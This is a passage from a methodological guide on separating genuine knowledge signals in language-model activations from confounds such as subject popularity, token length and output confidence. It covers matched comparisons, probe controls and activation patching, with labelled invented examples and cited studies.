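Popularity can shift an internal measure even when recall of the fact in question is the same. Geva and colleagues' enrichment measure, for example, depends on Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. A famous subject has more and longer paragraphs, so more tokens match by chance. A famous subject's vector may also hold more general information, such as a politician's party, country and office, without holding the birthplace that the prompt asks for. The answer's popularity matters in later layers. A big city's name is a likely completion of almost any birthplace prompt, so it may rise to the top of a logit-lens reading early, even for a player whose birthplace did not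 appear in the training data.

### Token frequency and length

The tokenizer gives most of the length measures: the number of tokens in the subject's name, in the whole prompt and in the answer, and the position of the token where the researcher takes the measurement. For frequency, the researcher counts how often each token appears in the training text or in a large public sample. The count for the rarest token in a name should have its own column, because an average over the name can hide a rare token.

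The number and rarity of the tokens in a name correlate with whether the model answers correctly, mostly because both are related to the subject's popularity. Tokenizers reserve single tokens for strings that occur often, so the names of obscure people tend to break into more and rarer tokens. But an unknown John Smith has a name made of two very common tokens, while most tokenizers split the name of the famous Georgian footballer Khvicha Kvaratskhelia into many. Researchers can use such cases to separate the effect of a rare spelling from the effect of a rare subject.

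Rare tokens can weaken an internal signal even in tasks that need no factual knowledge, as Niu and colleagues found for induction heads. Name length can also distort attention measurements, because an attention head's weights sum to 1 over the tokens it can see. If a head spreads its attention evenly over an eight-token prompt, a two-token name gets 25% of it. If the name has five tokens instead, the prompt has eleven and the name gets 45%. Someone who treats attention to the subject as a sign of retrieval would score the longer name higher, although the head behaves the same way on both. Dividing by the number of tokens in the name corrects this, but it favors shorter names when a head attends only to the name's last token. If that token gets 40% of the head's attention in both prompts, the average per token is 20% for the short name and 8% for the long one.

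The wording of the template determines what the measured vector can contain, because each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. The vector at "Obama" can reflect the question in "The birthplace of Barack Obama is the city of" but not in "Barack Obama was born in the city of", where the question comes after the name. If one group of facts contains more templates of the first kind, subject vectors will differ between the groups for that reason alone.

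Templates also vary with the relation, and some relations are much harder than others. Llama-3-8B answered 71.5% of Ni and colleagues' film questions correctly and 13.4% of their birthplace questions. In a pool with equal numbers of both, film questions make up 84% of the known group and 25% of the unknown group. A probe at the final position that recognised only the template would reach an AUROC of 0.5 + (0.84 − 0.25) / 2, about 0.80.

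Several groups have tested length, usually that of the generated answer, as a baseline for error detectors. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three question sets and found that simple scores based on the mean and standard deviation of answer length rivalled or beat semantic entropy, a detector that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary. This is partly because of how answers are labelled. Many studies mark an answer correct if its ROUGE-L score, which measures word overlap with a reference, exceeds 0.3. When the reference is one word and a correct answer of n words contains it, the score is 2/(n + 1). "The capital of France is Paris" has six words and scores 0.29, so the rule marks it wrong. The label then partly measures length, which makes any detector that responds to length appear more accurate. When a language model judged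 the answers instead, the AUROC of EigenScore, which compares internal states across several sampled answers, fell from 0.873 to 0.669 for Mistral on one question set, but semantic entropy did better for Llama on another.

Answer length tends to predict hallucination better when answers are long. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of models that interpret chest X-rays, a logistic regression on length alone reached an AUROC of 0.843, and adding confidence and two other features raised it only to 0.858. On targeted questions with short answers, length scored 0.449, slightly worse than guessing. Questions about facts with one-name answers resemble these short-answer questions, unless the model is free to add an explanation. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), one model's error rate rose from 0.27 for the shortest fifth of its answers to 0.85 for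 the longest, but length did not explain the performance of every uncertainty score tested.

A researcher can check whether a particular score tracks length in two ways. The first is to correlate the score with length while holding correctness fixed. When *The First Token Knows* (2026) did this for a confidence score taken from the first answer token, the correlations with answer length on PopQA shrank from between −0.13 and −0.16 to between −0.02 and −0.04, but on TriviaQA they stayed near −0.18 for two of the three models. The second is to compute the AUROC separately within bands of similar length. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026), a detector that reads a model's internal states had an AUROC between 0.955 and 0.980 in every quarter of the length distribution, and 0.865 on the longest tenth, which had only 31 examples. For a score read from the prompt before the model answers,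 the baseline is a token count, and Brzezinka includes such baselines for Bielik.

### Output confidence

The usual measures are the probability of the first answer token, the average probability over all the answer's tokens, and the entropy of the next-token distribution. These can give different results. If a model gives the first piece of a four-piece name a probability of 0.2 and each later piece 0.99, because the first piece nearly determines the rest, the average is 0.79 but the probability of the whole name is 0.19. Ni and colleagues use the average, which makes models look more confident about long names. For comparing known and unknown facts, the first-token probability or the product over the whole name is safer, although the product tends to fall as names get longer.

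Confidence tracks correctness fairly well. Ni and colleagues found that confidence alone separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.839, averaged over their models and question sets. Yet the average confidence on wrong answers was 0.765. When they trained a small network to predict correctness from confidence, adding the co-occurrence of subject and generated answer as an input raised its AUROC from 0.840 to 0.877. This measure of popularity therefore carries information about correctness that confidence lacks.

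Confidence in wrong answers also depends on popularity. The partial correlation between confidence and the co-occurrence of the subject with the wrong answer was 0.50 for films and 0.66 for songs in ChatGPT, and 0.27 and 0.46 in Llama-3-8B. For birthplaces it was near zero or slightly negative, perhaps because the co-occurrence counts were so low. The unknown group thus mixes high-confidence errors about strongly associated pairs with low-confidence errors about weakly associated ones.

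Abdallah and colleagues studied this in multiple-choice questions whose wrong options they selected by popularity. Across 22 models on one question set, they grouped the chosen options by page views on a scale where the most popular option in each question scores 1:

| Popularity of the chosen option | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Low (up to 0.3) | 0.526 | 0.464 |
| Medium (0.3 to 0.7) | 0.572 | 0.565 |
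| High (above 0.7) | 0.524 | 0.035 |

Part of the sharp drop in accuracy comes from the test design. In the condition meant to mislead the models most, every wrong option is more popular than the right one, so a model that picks the most popular option is always wrong. This also explains why 99.8% of errors in this condition went to an option more popular than the correct one. The popular options did not make the questions harder overall, as Llama-3-8B scored 45.5% with them and 44.9% with random ones. The useful result is that the models were about as confident in popular choices that were nearly always wrong as in unpopular ones that were right almost half the time.

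Confidence affects activations most in the upper layers at the final position, because the model computes its output distribution from the last-layer vector there. Suppose a model has learned nothing about two obscure people. Asked for one person's occupation, it answers "politician" with a probability of 0.8. Asked where the other was born, it spreads its probability over dozens of cities. The model recalls nothing in either case, but the late-layer vectors differ. A probe that reads confidence from those vectors will separate known from unknown facts on average but misclassify the confident errors. *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) reports that detectors based on confidence alone all missed most such errors.

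### The balance table

A balance table has one row for each factor and shows how far apart the known and unknown groups are. The researcher starts from a spreadsheet with one line per fact, containing its label and every measure described so far. The researcher then takes the logarithm of page views and co-occurrence counts, because otherwise a few subjects like Obama dominate the mean. Missing counts need their own marker. Ni and colleagues set missing values to zero, which works for a practical detector but mixes subjects missing from the database with subjects nobody writes about.

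The group means show the direction of an imbalance, and the standardised mean difference shows its size in a unit that allows comparison between rows:

d = (mean_known − mean_unknown) / √((s²_known + s²_unknown) / 2)

Here s is the standard deviation within a group. For a given gap between the groups, a p-value shrinks as the number of facts grows, while d stays about the same, so d measures the size of the imbalance separately from the sample size. In non-randomised medical studies, researchers commonly treat groups as balanced when the absolute value of d is below 0.1.

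The table below uses invented figures for 500 known and 500 unknown facts, with standard deviations in brackets. The last column gives the AUROC of each factor alone as a predictor of the label. If a factor is roughly normally distributed in both groups, AUROC = Φ(d / √2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A d of 0.1 then corresponds to an AUROC of 0.53, a d of 0.5 to 0.64, and a d of 1.0 to 0.76.

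| Factor | Known | Unknown | d | AUROC alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page views per month (log₁₀) | 3.9 (0.9) | 3.0 (0.9) | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Articles naming subject and true answer (log₁₀ of count + 1) | 1.2 (0.7) | 0.4 (0.5) | 1.32 | 0.82 |
| Tokens in the subject's name | 2.6 (1.0) | 3.4 (1.2) | −0.72 | 0.30 |
| Tokens in the prompt | 9.1 (1.8) | 9.8 (2.0) | −0.37 | 0.40 |
| Share of prompts about birthplaces | 0.20 | 0.54 | −0.75 | 0.33 |
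| Probability of the first answer token | 0.71 (0.22) | 0.38 (0.24) | 1.43 | 0.84 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means that lower values go with known facts, so a detector that gives short names higher scores would have an AUROC of 0.70. An internal score with an AUROC of 0.80 would be no better on these data than co-occurrence alone. Confidence belongs in the table even if the researcher decides not to match on it, because a probe can still be detecting a mediator. The answer's popularity is worth splitting into two rows, one for the true answer and one for the generated answer, since the activations at the final position lead to the answer the model gives.

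Listing each factor in its own row does not show how much the factors overlap. The 0.70 for short names, for example, may reflect the popularity imbalance. A logistic regression on all the factors, tested on held-out facts, gives a combined figure. If that figure is only slightly higher than the one for the best single factor, as with length in *HalluCXR*, the other factors add little.

In small datasets, a factor can appear to separate the groups by chance. With 500 facts in each group, a factor unrelated to whether a fact is known will have an AUROC between about 0.46 and 0.54 in 95% of samples. With 50 in each group, the range is 0.39 to 0.61. The groups can also differ in ways that d and AUROC miss. If all the known facts have three-token names, while half the unknown facts have two-token names and half have four-token names, d is zero and the AUROC is 0.5, but a probe that can represent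 each length separately could classify the facts perfectly. A histogram of each factor for each group shows such differences.

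## Building a matched comparison

A matched comparison narrows the gaps in the balance table by comparing known facts only with unknown facts that resemble them. Statisticians have matched cases in this way since the 1940s, mostly to study treatments they could not assign at random. Stuart (2010), in *Matching Methods for Causal Inference*, divides such a study into a design stage, in which the researcher chooses the cases to compare without using the outcome, and an analysis stage, in which the researcher looks at the outcome. In a study of a language model, the outcome is the internal measure, so the researcher should settle on the matched set before looking at any activations. The researcher can then safely try several matched sets and keep the best balanced one, because the choice cannot favour a striking result.

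### Choosing the facts

The researcher first writes down the claim, specifying how facts are labelled known or unknown, what internal measure is used, where in the prompt it is taken, and which facts the claim should cover. For example, the claim might be "Among people with equal training exposure, the subject vector in the middle layers is longer when the model answers the birthplace question correctly." Exposure is a confound for this claim, but it would not be for a claim that the vector tracks general familiarity.

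The comparison sorts facts by the model's answer, which comes after the activation. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2020) shows that selecting cases by their outcome usually distorts the estimated size of a cause's effect on that outcome, but still allows a valid test of whether the effect is zero. A matched gap can therefore show that an internal score and correctness are related among similar facts, but not how much accuracy would rise if someone raised the score.

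Next, the researcher fixes the relation and the template, comparing birthplace questions only with other birthplace questions in the same wording. This removes the difference in difficulty between relations, which was very large for Ni and colleagues' film and birthplace questions. The result then applies to only one wording, and testing a second template shows whether it extends further.

Known and unknown facts that share a template still have to match on training exposure and token count. Requiring exact agreement on many factors quickly leaves few pairs. Stuart cites a 1947 study that started with 671 treated people and 523 controls and found only 23 pairs that agreed on six categories. A common alternative is the propensity score, which here is the estimated probability that a fact is known, given its popularity, token counts and other listed factors. Researchers usually estimate it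 with a logistic regression and pair facts whose scores are close. They often set a maximum distance, called a caliper, of about 0.25 standard deviations of the score on the log-odds scale.

Propensity scores balance the groups as a whole, but the two facts in a pair can still differ a lot. A moderately obscure person with a two-token name may have the same score as a more famous person with a five-token name, which is a problem for attention measurements because they depend on the length of the name. With only a few factors, it is simpler to require that the two facts have the same number of tokens in the name and in the prompt, and page views within the same narrow band. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) used a similar rule for longer texts, keeping the lengths of right and wrong responses within 20% of each other so that a detector could not rely on length.

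Some facts will have no counterpart. Cheang and colleagues found that in the lowest popularity bin, 94% of LLaMA-3-8B's answers were unassociated errors and 5% were correct, or about 19 unassociated errors for every correct answer. In the highest bin, 34% were unassociated errors and 52% were correct, or only about 0.65 unassociated errors for every correct answer. Matching can handle this imbalance, but only by discarding facts. Readers can tell which facts the result covers if researchers discard them by a rule such as "no subjects with fewer than 100 page views a month", but not if they use a cut-off on the propensity score.

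The researcher then recomputes the balance table on the matched facts. Stuart recommends using the same standard deviation before and after matching, because matching also narrows the spread within each group, which can make a smaller gap look larger in standardised units. She considers a later regression trustworthy only if the standardised difference is below 0.25 and the ratio of the two groups' variances is between 0.5 and 2. Medical studies commonly use a stricter limit of 0.1 for the standardised difference. The table should include factors not used in the matching, such as the answer's popularity and the frequency of the rarest token in the name.

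A classifier that sees only the text provides a further check. *PARALLAX* (2026) trained one on text embeddings and compared it with detectors that read a model's internal states. Where the text classifier does as well as an internal detector, the paper treats the detector as responding to phrasing. On RAGTruth, one of its six collections, all 22 detection methods had AUROCs between 0.43 and 0.57, and none was significantly better than chance. In a matched set with one template, only the subject's name varies, so if a text classifier still separates known from unknown facts, the names differ in some way the researcher has not matched, such as typical nationality.

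### Four ways to estimate the gap

The invented dataset of 1,000 facts can show what each method recovers. The counts are unchanged, but the score is now 0.10 higher for known facts within each popularity group.

| | Known facts | Unknown facts |
|---|---|---|
| Popular subjects | 400 facts, score 0.85 | 100 facts, score 0.75 |
| Obscure subjects | 100 facts, score 0.45 | 400 facts, score 0.35 |
| Mean score | 0.77 | 0.43 |

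The raw gap is 0.34. Popularity accounts for 0.24 of it, and a good adjustment should leave 0.10.

*Stratification* applies the adjustment formula to the popularity groups. Here it gives 0.10 in both groups and overall. It assumes that subjects within a group are similar enough to compare. Real page views are continuous, so the number of groups matters. Stuart reports the statistician William Cochran's 1968 finding that five groups remove at least 90% of the bias from one such factor. With several factors, researchers can form the groups from the propensity score.

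*One-to-one matching* pairs each of the 100 unknown popular facts with one of the 400 known ones, and each of the 100 known obscure facts with one of the 400 unknown ones. In the resulting 200 pairs, the known facts average 0.65 and the unknown ones 0.55, so the gap is again 0.10. The method discards 600 facts, but if individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 around their averages, the standard error rises only from 0.016 with stratification on all 1,000 facts to 0.020, because the smaller group in each comparison limits precision anyway. The loss of precision is greater when good matches are scarce. Researchers can then reuse a scarce fact in several pairs, but should check how often they do so, since the estimate may come to depend on a few facts.

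*Regression adjustment* fits an equation to all the facts:

score = a + b × known + c × popular

Here "known" and "popular" are 1 or 0, and b is the adjusted gap, which is 0.10. The equation has the right form because the researcher invented the data to fit it. With real data, someone might assume that the score changes linearly with the logarithm of page views when it levels off for very famous subjects, and part of the resulting error can end up in b. Stuart cites simulations in which regression increased the bias when the relationship was moderately curved and the groups were far apart. She recommends matching first, then using regression to remove the small remaining imbalances.

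*Adding the internal measure to a model* shows how much the measure improves predictions based on the four external factors (popularity, token frequency, prompt length and output confidence). The researcher trains one classifier on these factors to predict whether a fact is known, trains another that also includes the internal score, and compares the two on held-out facts. In the invented data, popularity is the only external factor. With the same scatter of 0.2, popularity alone has an AUROC of 0.80, the score alone 0.83 and the two together 0.84. Although the score does better than popularity on its own, adding it to popularity raises the AUROC by only 0.04. Within either popularity group, the score's AUROC is 0.64. The overall improvement is small because 68% of the pairs that the AUROC compares contain one popular and one obscure subject, and in those pairs popularity usually determines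 which ranks higher.

Ni and colleagues used this design to test whether co-occurrence adds anything to confidence. They compared two neural networks of the same size, one given only confidence and the other given both confidence and the co-occurrence count, so any gain cannot come from a more flexible classifier. With the natural mix of right and wrong answers, adding the count raised AUROC by 0.041. The gain fell to 0.017 when they trained on some question sets and tested on another with a different relation.

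These methods agree in the example because the gap is the same in both popularity groups. Suppose instead that it is 0.16 for popular subjects and 0.04 for obscure ones.

| Method | Main assumption | Facts the result describes | Result with gaps of 0.16 and 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratification, weighted by all facts | Subjects within a group are alike | The whole dataset | 0.10 |
| Stratification, weighted by known facts | The same | Facts that the model knows | 0.136 |
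| One-to-one matching | Paired facts are alike on every confounder | Facts that have a counterpart | 0.10 |
| Regression with one gap for all facts | The equation has the right form | Mostly facts at popularity levels where right and wrong answers are both common | 0.10 |
| Adding the measure to a classifier | The classifier uses the other factors fully | The mix of facts in the test set | AUROC rises from 0.80 to 0.84 |

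Weighting the average by the unknown facts gives a gap of 0.064, less than half the 0.136 obtained by weighting by the known facts. Both figures are correct, but the first is the average gap for the unknown facts and the second is the average gap for the known ones. In the 200 matched pairs, the model answers half the popular facts and half the obscure facts correctly, whereas in the full dataset it answers 80% and 20% correctly. A regression that estimates one gap for all popularity levels weights each level by the number of known facts times the number of unknown ones, divided by the total. That weight is 80 for both groups here, but only 9.8 for a group with 490 known facts and 10 unknown ones. All of the methods also assume that no important confounder is missing from the list, which no data can confirm.

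### Uncertainty and the choice of layer

A dataset often includes several facts about one person and several wordings of each fact. If Obama's vector is unusually long, it will be long in every prompt about him, so ten prompts about him provide much less evidence than ten prompts about ten people. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought the standard treatment of such clusters to language-model evaluation. To get a 95% interval for the adjusted gap, the researcher draws subjects at random with replacement, keeps all the facts about each subject drawn, recomputes the gap, and repeats this several thousand times. The interval is the middle 95% of the results. The library *evalci* (2026) implements the same kind of resampling for repeated answers to one question and for questions that share a passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*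 (2026) applies it to paraphrases and cites Messing (2026), who found that the standard errors in typical evaluations were 40% to 60% too small.

Suppose that the 1,000 invented facts come from 250 subjects with four facts each, that all four facts about a subject have the same label, and that the scores of two facts about one subject have a correlation of 0.5 within their group. The variance of the estimated gap is then 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 times as large as it would be for independent facts. The standard error rises from 0.016 to 0.025, and the 95% interval for the gap widens from 0.07–0.13 to 0.05–0.15. When training a probe, all facts about a subject should also be on the same side of the train/test split. If one of Obama's facts is in the training set and another is in the test set, the probe can succeed by recognising Obama.

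Researchers often measure every layer and report the best one. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), for example, defines the best layer as the one with the highest mean AUROC over three random seeds. If the same facts are used to choose the layer and report its score, chance inflates the score. With 200 known and 200 unknown facts, the AUROC of a measure that can't distinguish them varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.029. The highest of 32 such measures, if they were independent, would average about 0.56. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the inflation for a 32-layer model is smaller, but it can still matter when the adjusted AUROC is 0.60.

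The problem shrinks as the dataset grows. *Grounding Probes* (2026) estimated it by choosing the best of 84 configurations on a random half of 2,700 responses and scoring it on the other half, repeating this 400 times. The chosen configuration scored on average only 0.002 higher on the first half than on the second. Matched sets are usually much smaller, because matching discards facts.

Setting aside some subjects for choosing the layer and using the rest for the estimate solves the problem but requires more data. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, assigned questions to development, selection and test sets, chose the layer on the development set, and analysed each test set once. He judged layers by how well they encoded the variable of interest, not by the size of the intervention's effect, because choosing the layer where an intervention works guarantees the finding that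 it works there.

A permutation test can check the best layer without a separate set of facts. The researcher shuffles the labels "known" and "unknown" within each popularity group, recomputes the measure at every layer, records the highest value, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The real best layer counts as evidence only if its value exceeds 95% of the recorded ones. If the shuffling mixes popular with obscure subjects, a measure that detects only fame will pass the test. Alternatively, the researcher can compute a p-value for each layer and correct for the number of layers, as *evalci* does for comparisons between models. The correction has to cover every layer tested, including those the paper does not mention.

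Probes can also score well for reasons that have little to do with the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training the same kind of probe on a made-up task, such as predicting a random label assigned to each word. A probe that does well on the made-up task can memorise arbitrary labels, so its success on the real task is weaker evidence about the activations. They called the difference between the two scores selectivity.

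*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapted this idea to a confounder. Its probes predicted whether patching a hidden state from a written chain of reasoning into a run without that reasoning would let the model answer correctly. Early states succeeded more often than late ones, so a probe might predict success from a state's position alone. The control shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate but broke any other link between states and labels. All 50 probes beat their controls, with AUROC higher by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

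For known and unknown facts, the equivalent control shuffles the labels within popularity groups. In the first version of the invented dataset, where the score depends only on popularity, the probe and the control both reach 0.80, so selectivity is zero. In the version with a true gap of 0.10 and scatter of 0.2, a probe that reads the score reaches 0.83 and its control reaches 0.77. The difference of 0.06 looks small for the same reason as before, and the AUROC within each popularity group shows the signal more clearly.

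Selectivity is a debatable measure of a probe's quality. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that did well on other tests reached 74.48% accuracy on a task with a random part-of-speech label for each word, only about 20 points below its accuracy on the real task. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe could have learned the random task. Shuffling labels within popularity groups avoids much of this problem, because the researcher expects the activations to encode popularity and uses the control to measure how accurate the probe can be using popularity alone.

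### What a poor popularity proxy costs

Every method so far has relied on correct popularity groups. Suppose again that the score is 0.8 for every popular subject and 0.4 for every obscure one, so the raw gap of 0.24 is due to popularity alone. The researcher can measure popularity only by page views, which put one in five known facts and one in five unknown facts in the wrong group.

| Group according to page views | Known facts | Unknown facts | Gap |
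|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 320 popular, 20 obscure: mean 0.776 | 80 popular, 80 obscure: mean 0.600 | 0.176 |
| Obscure | 80 popular, 80 obscure: mean 0.600 | 20 popular, 320 obscure: mean 0.424 | 0.176 |

If page views put one fact in five in the wrong popularity group, adjusting for popularity reduces the false gap only from 0.24 to about 0.18. Nearly all the known facts in the "popular" group are about popular subjects, but half of the unknown facts there are about obscure ones. The false gap is still 0.11 when one fact in ten is misplaced, and 0.06 when one in 20 is. If the true gap is 0.10 and one fact in five is misplaced, the adjusted estimate is 0.28.

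The error also makes internal measures look better than they are in the fourth design, where the researcher adds the measure to a classifier. In this example, page views alone give an AUROC of 0.68. Adding the internal score raises it to 0.80 because the score tracks popularity more accurately than page views do, even though it contains no information about whether the model knows the particular fact. Real internal measures may well have this advantage, because the model's activations come from training on the text itself, while page views come from what Wikipedia readers look up.

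Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, demonstrate the same problem with ice cream sales and swimming-pool deaths, both of which rise in hot weather. In one simulated set of 120 days, the two had a correlation of 0.49. Adjusting for recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, but adjusting for people's ratings of how hot the day felt reduced it only to 0.33. Those ratings had a reliability of 0.40, meaning real temperature accounted for 40% of their variance. The false relationship remained statistically significant after adjusting for the ratings in 92% of 10,000 repetitions.

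A larger dataset does not remove the bias left by a badly measured confounder, because it only narrows the interval around the wrong value. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated that with 3,000 cases, moderate correlations of 0.3 and a reliability of 0.8 for both predictors, a test with a nominal false positive rate of 5% has an actual rate of 16%. At a reliability of 0.4, the rate is 48%. They also reported that false positives are most common at middling reliability. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* (2025) disputes that pattern and attributes it to the assumption that the predictor and the confounder are equally reliable. A badly measured confounder still leaves bias, and the dispute concerns how that bias varies with reliability.

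Page views are least reliable for obscure subjects, where studies of errors most need them. Mozafari and colleagues found that, for these subjects, page views were almost unrelated to counts in the training text. The best remedy is to study a model with public training data, such as OLMo, and count names directly. Otherwise, researchers can combine proxies whose errors are at least partly different, such as page views, language editions and co-occurrence counts. Adjusting for another possible proxy, the log-probability that the model gives to a bare name, may remove part of the effect under study because it comes from the same network as the internal measure.

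When no good count exists, the researcher can calculate how much error would explain the result. In the invented data, an adjusted gap of 0.18 could be entirely false if page views misplace one fact in five. The researcher can also estimate an effect on something that should show none, a check Stuart recommends for matched studies in general. For example, the researcher can keep the labels from the birthplace question but take the measurement while the model answers a question about the same person's occupation. If the gap is just as large, it probably reflects the model's general familiarity with the person.

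### Why confidence is different

Popularity, token frequency and prompt length are fixed before the model processes the prompt, but output confidence can be a mediator between the internal state and the answer. Stuart advises against matching on any variable that the supposed cause may have affected. Cinelli and colleagues also advise against adjusting for consequences of a mediator, since this partly adjusts for the mediator itself. Answer length and the model's stated confidence can both be such consequences.

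Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) show in *Not always towards the null* that adjusting for a mediator can bias an effect in any direction, so a gap that survives adjustment is not necessarily more convincing. They simulated the effect of education on breast cancer, with smoking as a mediator. The risk difference was 0.02 before adjusting for smoking and 0.13 after, because education lowered the risk by reducing smoking but raised it by other routes, and the adjustment removed only the protective route.

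Confidence can also be a collider, because the model may be confident for reasons unrelated to the internal state. Suppose there are 1,000 invented facts, half with a strong internal state and half with a weak one. In each group, half the facts have a prompt that favours a default answer, such as "politician". Either a strong state or a default prompt is enough to make the model confident. The model answers correctly for 20% of the facts with a default prompt and 60% of the others, regardless of the internal state.

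| | Strong state | Weak state |
|---|---|---|
| All facts | 200 of 500 right (40%) | 200 of 500 right (40%) |
| Confident facts only | 200 of 500 right (40%) | 50 of 250 right (20%) |

In the full dataset, the strength of the internal state is unrelated to accuracy. Among facts the model is confident about, a strong state seems to double accuracy. This happens because every confident fact with a weak state has a default prompt, and default prompts usually lead to wrong answers. Without a strong state, only a default prompt could have made the model confident.

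A detector could use the 20-point gap, because a confident answer is more likely to be wrong when the model's internal state is weak, but the gap is not evidence about how the model recalls facts. Matching on confidence therefore suits one question, whether the internal state helps predict errors beyond what the output probability already predicts. A study can report this comparison alongside one that does not match on confidence, as long as it does not present the matched comparison as a stricter version of the other.

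Matching on confidence also changes which facts the comparison covers. If the researcher pairs right answers with equally confident wrong ones, most low-confidence errors drop out. The unknown group is then mostly confident errors, which for films and songs often involve strong associations.

If the baseline averages the probability over the answer's tokens, a probe on the final layers could appear to add information just by recovering the first token's probability. The baseline should therefore include the first-token probability, the probability of the whole answer and the entropy of the next-token distribution. Westfall and Yarkoni warn against concluding that two measures capture different things because each predicts the outcome when controlling for the other. Two noisy measures of the same uncertainty will often both predict the outcome in this way.

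### Matched donors for activation patching

Activation patching copies an activation from one run, the donor, into another, the recipient. This changes the recipient's computation but does not show which property of the copied activation caused the effect. The choice of donor therefore matters as much as the choice of facts does in a matched comparison.

Suppose a model usually declines to say where Brenda Johnston was born, but copying in a middle-layer activation from the Obama prompt makes it 30 percentage points more likely to name a city. The activation may carry a signal that the model knows the answer, or the model may simply be more willing to answer questions about people it has often read about. To separate these explanations, the researcher needs a second donor who is as famous as Obama, has a name with the same number of tokens, and appears in the same template, but whose birthplace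 the model gets wrong. If that donor raises the probability by 27 points, only 3 of the 30 points can be credited to knowing the answer. Repeating the comparison with two equally obscure donors, one whose birthplace the model gets right and one whose birthplace it gets wrong, shows whether the difference depends on fame.

Eftekharizadeh's study shows how much of a patching effect can be generic. He gave models multiple-choice questions with a sentence in which an expert endorses a wrong option. The sentence raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models. He then tested whether a model's later explanation of its answer reuses what it computed from that sentence. Copying activations from the answering run into the explaining run moved the output measure by 0.194, and copying them from a run in which the expert endorsed a different wrong option moved it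 by 0.189. Without the second result, the first could be mistaken for evidence of reuse. In a further comparison, with a neutral sentence of equal token length as the baseline, the part of the effect that depended on which option the expert had named was −0.0017, with an interval from −0.041 to 0.022. Some of the patching effect may depend on the sentence's content, but at most a small part.

An earlier version of the experiment created a baseline by deleting the expert's sentence, but this invalidated the test because it shortened the prompt and shifted the positions of later tokens. Donor and recipient prompts in a study of factual recall therefore need the same number of tokens up to the patched position. Otherwise, the copied activation will carry information from the wrong position.

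Researchers also intervene with directions. For example, they subtract the average activation for unknown facts from the average for known facts and add the difference to the model's activations during a run. The usual control is a random direction with a similar spread to real activations. In one of Eftekharizadeh's models, the fitted direction had a clearly larger effect than such a random direction. But when he scrambled the labels and fitted a direction in the same way, it reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. For known and unknown facts, the labels should be scrambled only within popularity groups. Popular subjects then remain overrepresented in the group labelled "known", so the scrambled direction mostly points from obscure subjects towards famous ones. If the original direction has a larger effect than the scrambled one, popularity does not explain the difference.

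The size of the intervention also needs checking. Directions of equal length can still produce edits of different sizes, because erasing a direction removes only the activation's component along it. Cheang and colleagues found that subject vectors were weaker for unassociated errors, most of which concern less popular subjects, so copying a famous person's vector into an obscure person's prompt may change the activation more than copying it between two famous people. Eftekharizadeh reports the size of each edit next to its effect. In the one model that passed his test for a specific effect, the edits were unequal, so he does not treat the pass as proof that the explanation reuses the earlier computation.

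## Testing whether a familiarity signal is more than popularity

A familiarity signal is an activation pattern that separates subjects that appeared often in a model's training text from those that appeared rarely or never. Several researchers have found such patterns and proposed that models use them to distinguish known from unknown facts. Most of the supporting experiments compared famous subjects with obscure ones, so the patterns may reflect only how often a name appeared in training, not whether the model can answer a particular question about that subject.

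### Latents for known and unknown subjects

The best-known version of the claim comes from Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*. They took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata and asked Google's open models Gemma 2 2B and 9B for several attributes of each. For players these were birthplace, birth date and teams, and for cities they were country, population, elevation and coordinates. They called a subject known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest.

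They then ran a sparse autoencoder on the vector at the last token of each subject's name. For every latent, they computed the share of known subjects and the share of unknown subjects on which it was active, and took the difference:

separation score = f_known − f_unknown

A latent that is active on 80% of known players and 10% of unknown ones scores 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70. For latents that detect unknown subjects, the subtraction is reversed. The score was computed separately for players, films, cities and songs, and latents were ranked by the lowest of their four scores to find ones that work for every type of subject. Latents that were active on more than 2% of tokens in ordinary text were excluded. The best latents were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off.

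The top "known" latent was active on LeBron James, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine". The top "unknown" latent was active on "Wilson Brown", a made-up player, and on "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". Llama 3.1 8B has latents that behave similarly.

As a further check, the researchers collected 283 songs that came out after the models' training data ended.

| Share of these titles that activated the latent | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
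|---|---|---|---|
| "Known" latent | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |
| "Unknown" latent | 53% | 55% | 76% |

This test separates popularity from training exposure, which usually go together. A new song can be a hit and still be absent from the training text, and the latents mostly marked such songs as unfamiliar. The test does not separate exposure from knowledge, because the models had neither for these songs. The "unknown" latent also stayed off for 24% to 47% of the titles, even though the models could not have learned about the songs. Some of the titles probably repeat common phrases or the names of older songs, and Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that the titles may overlap with the training data.

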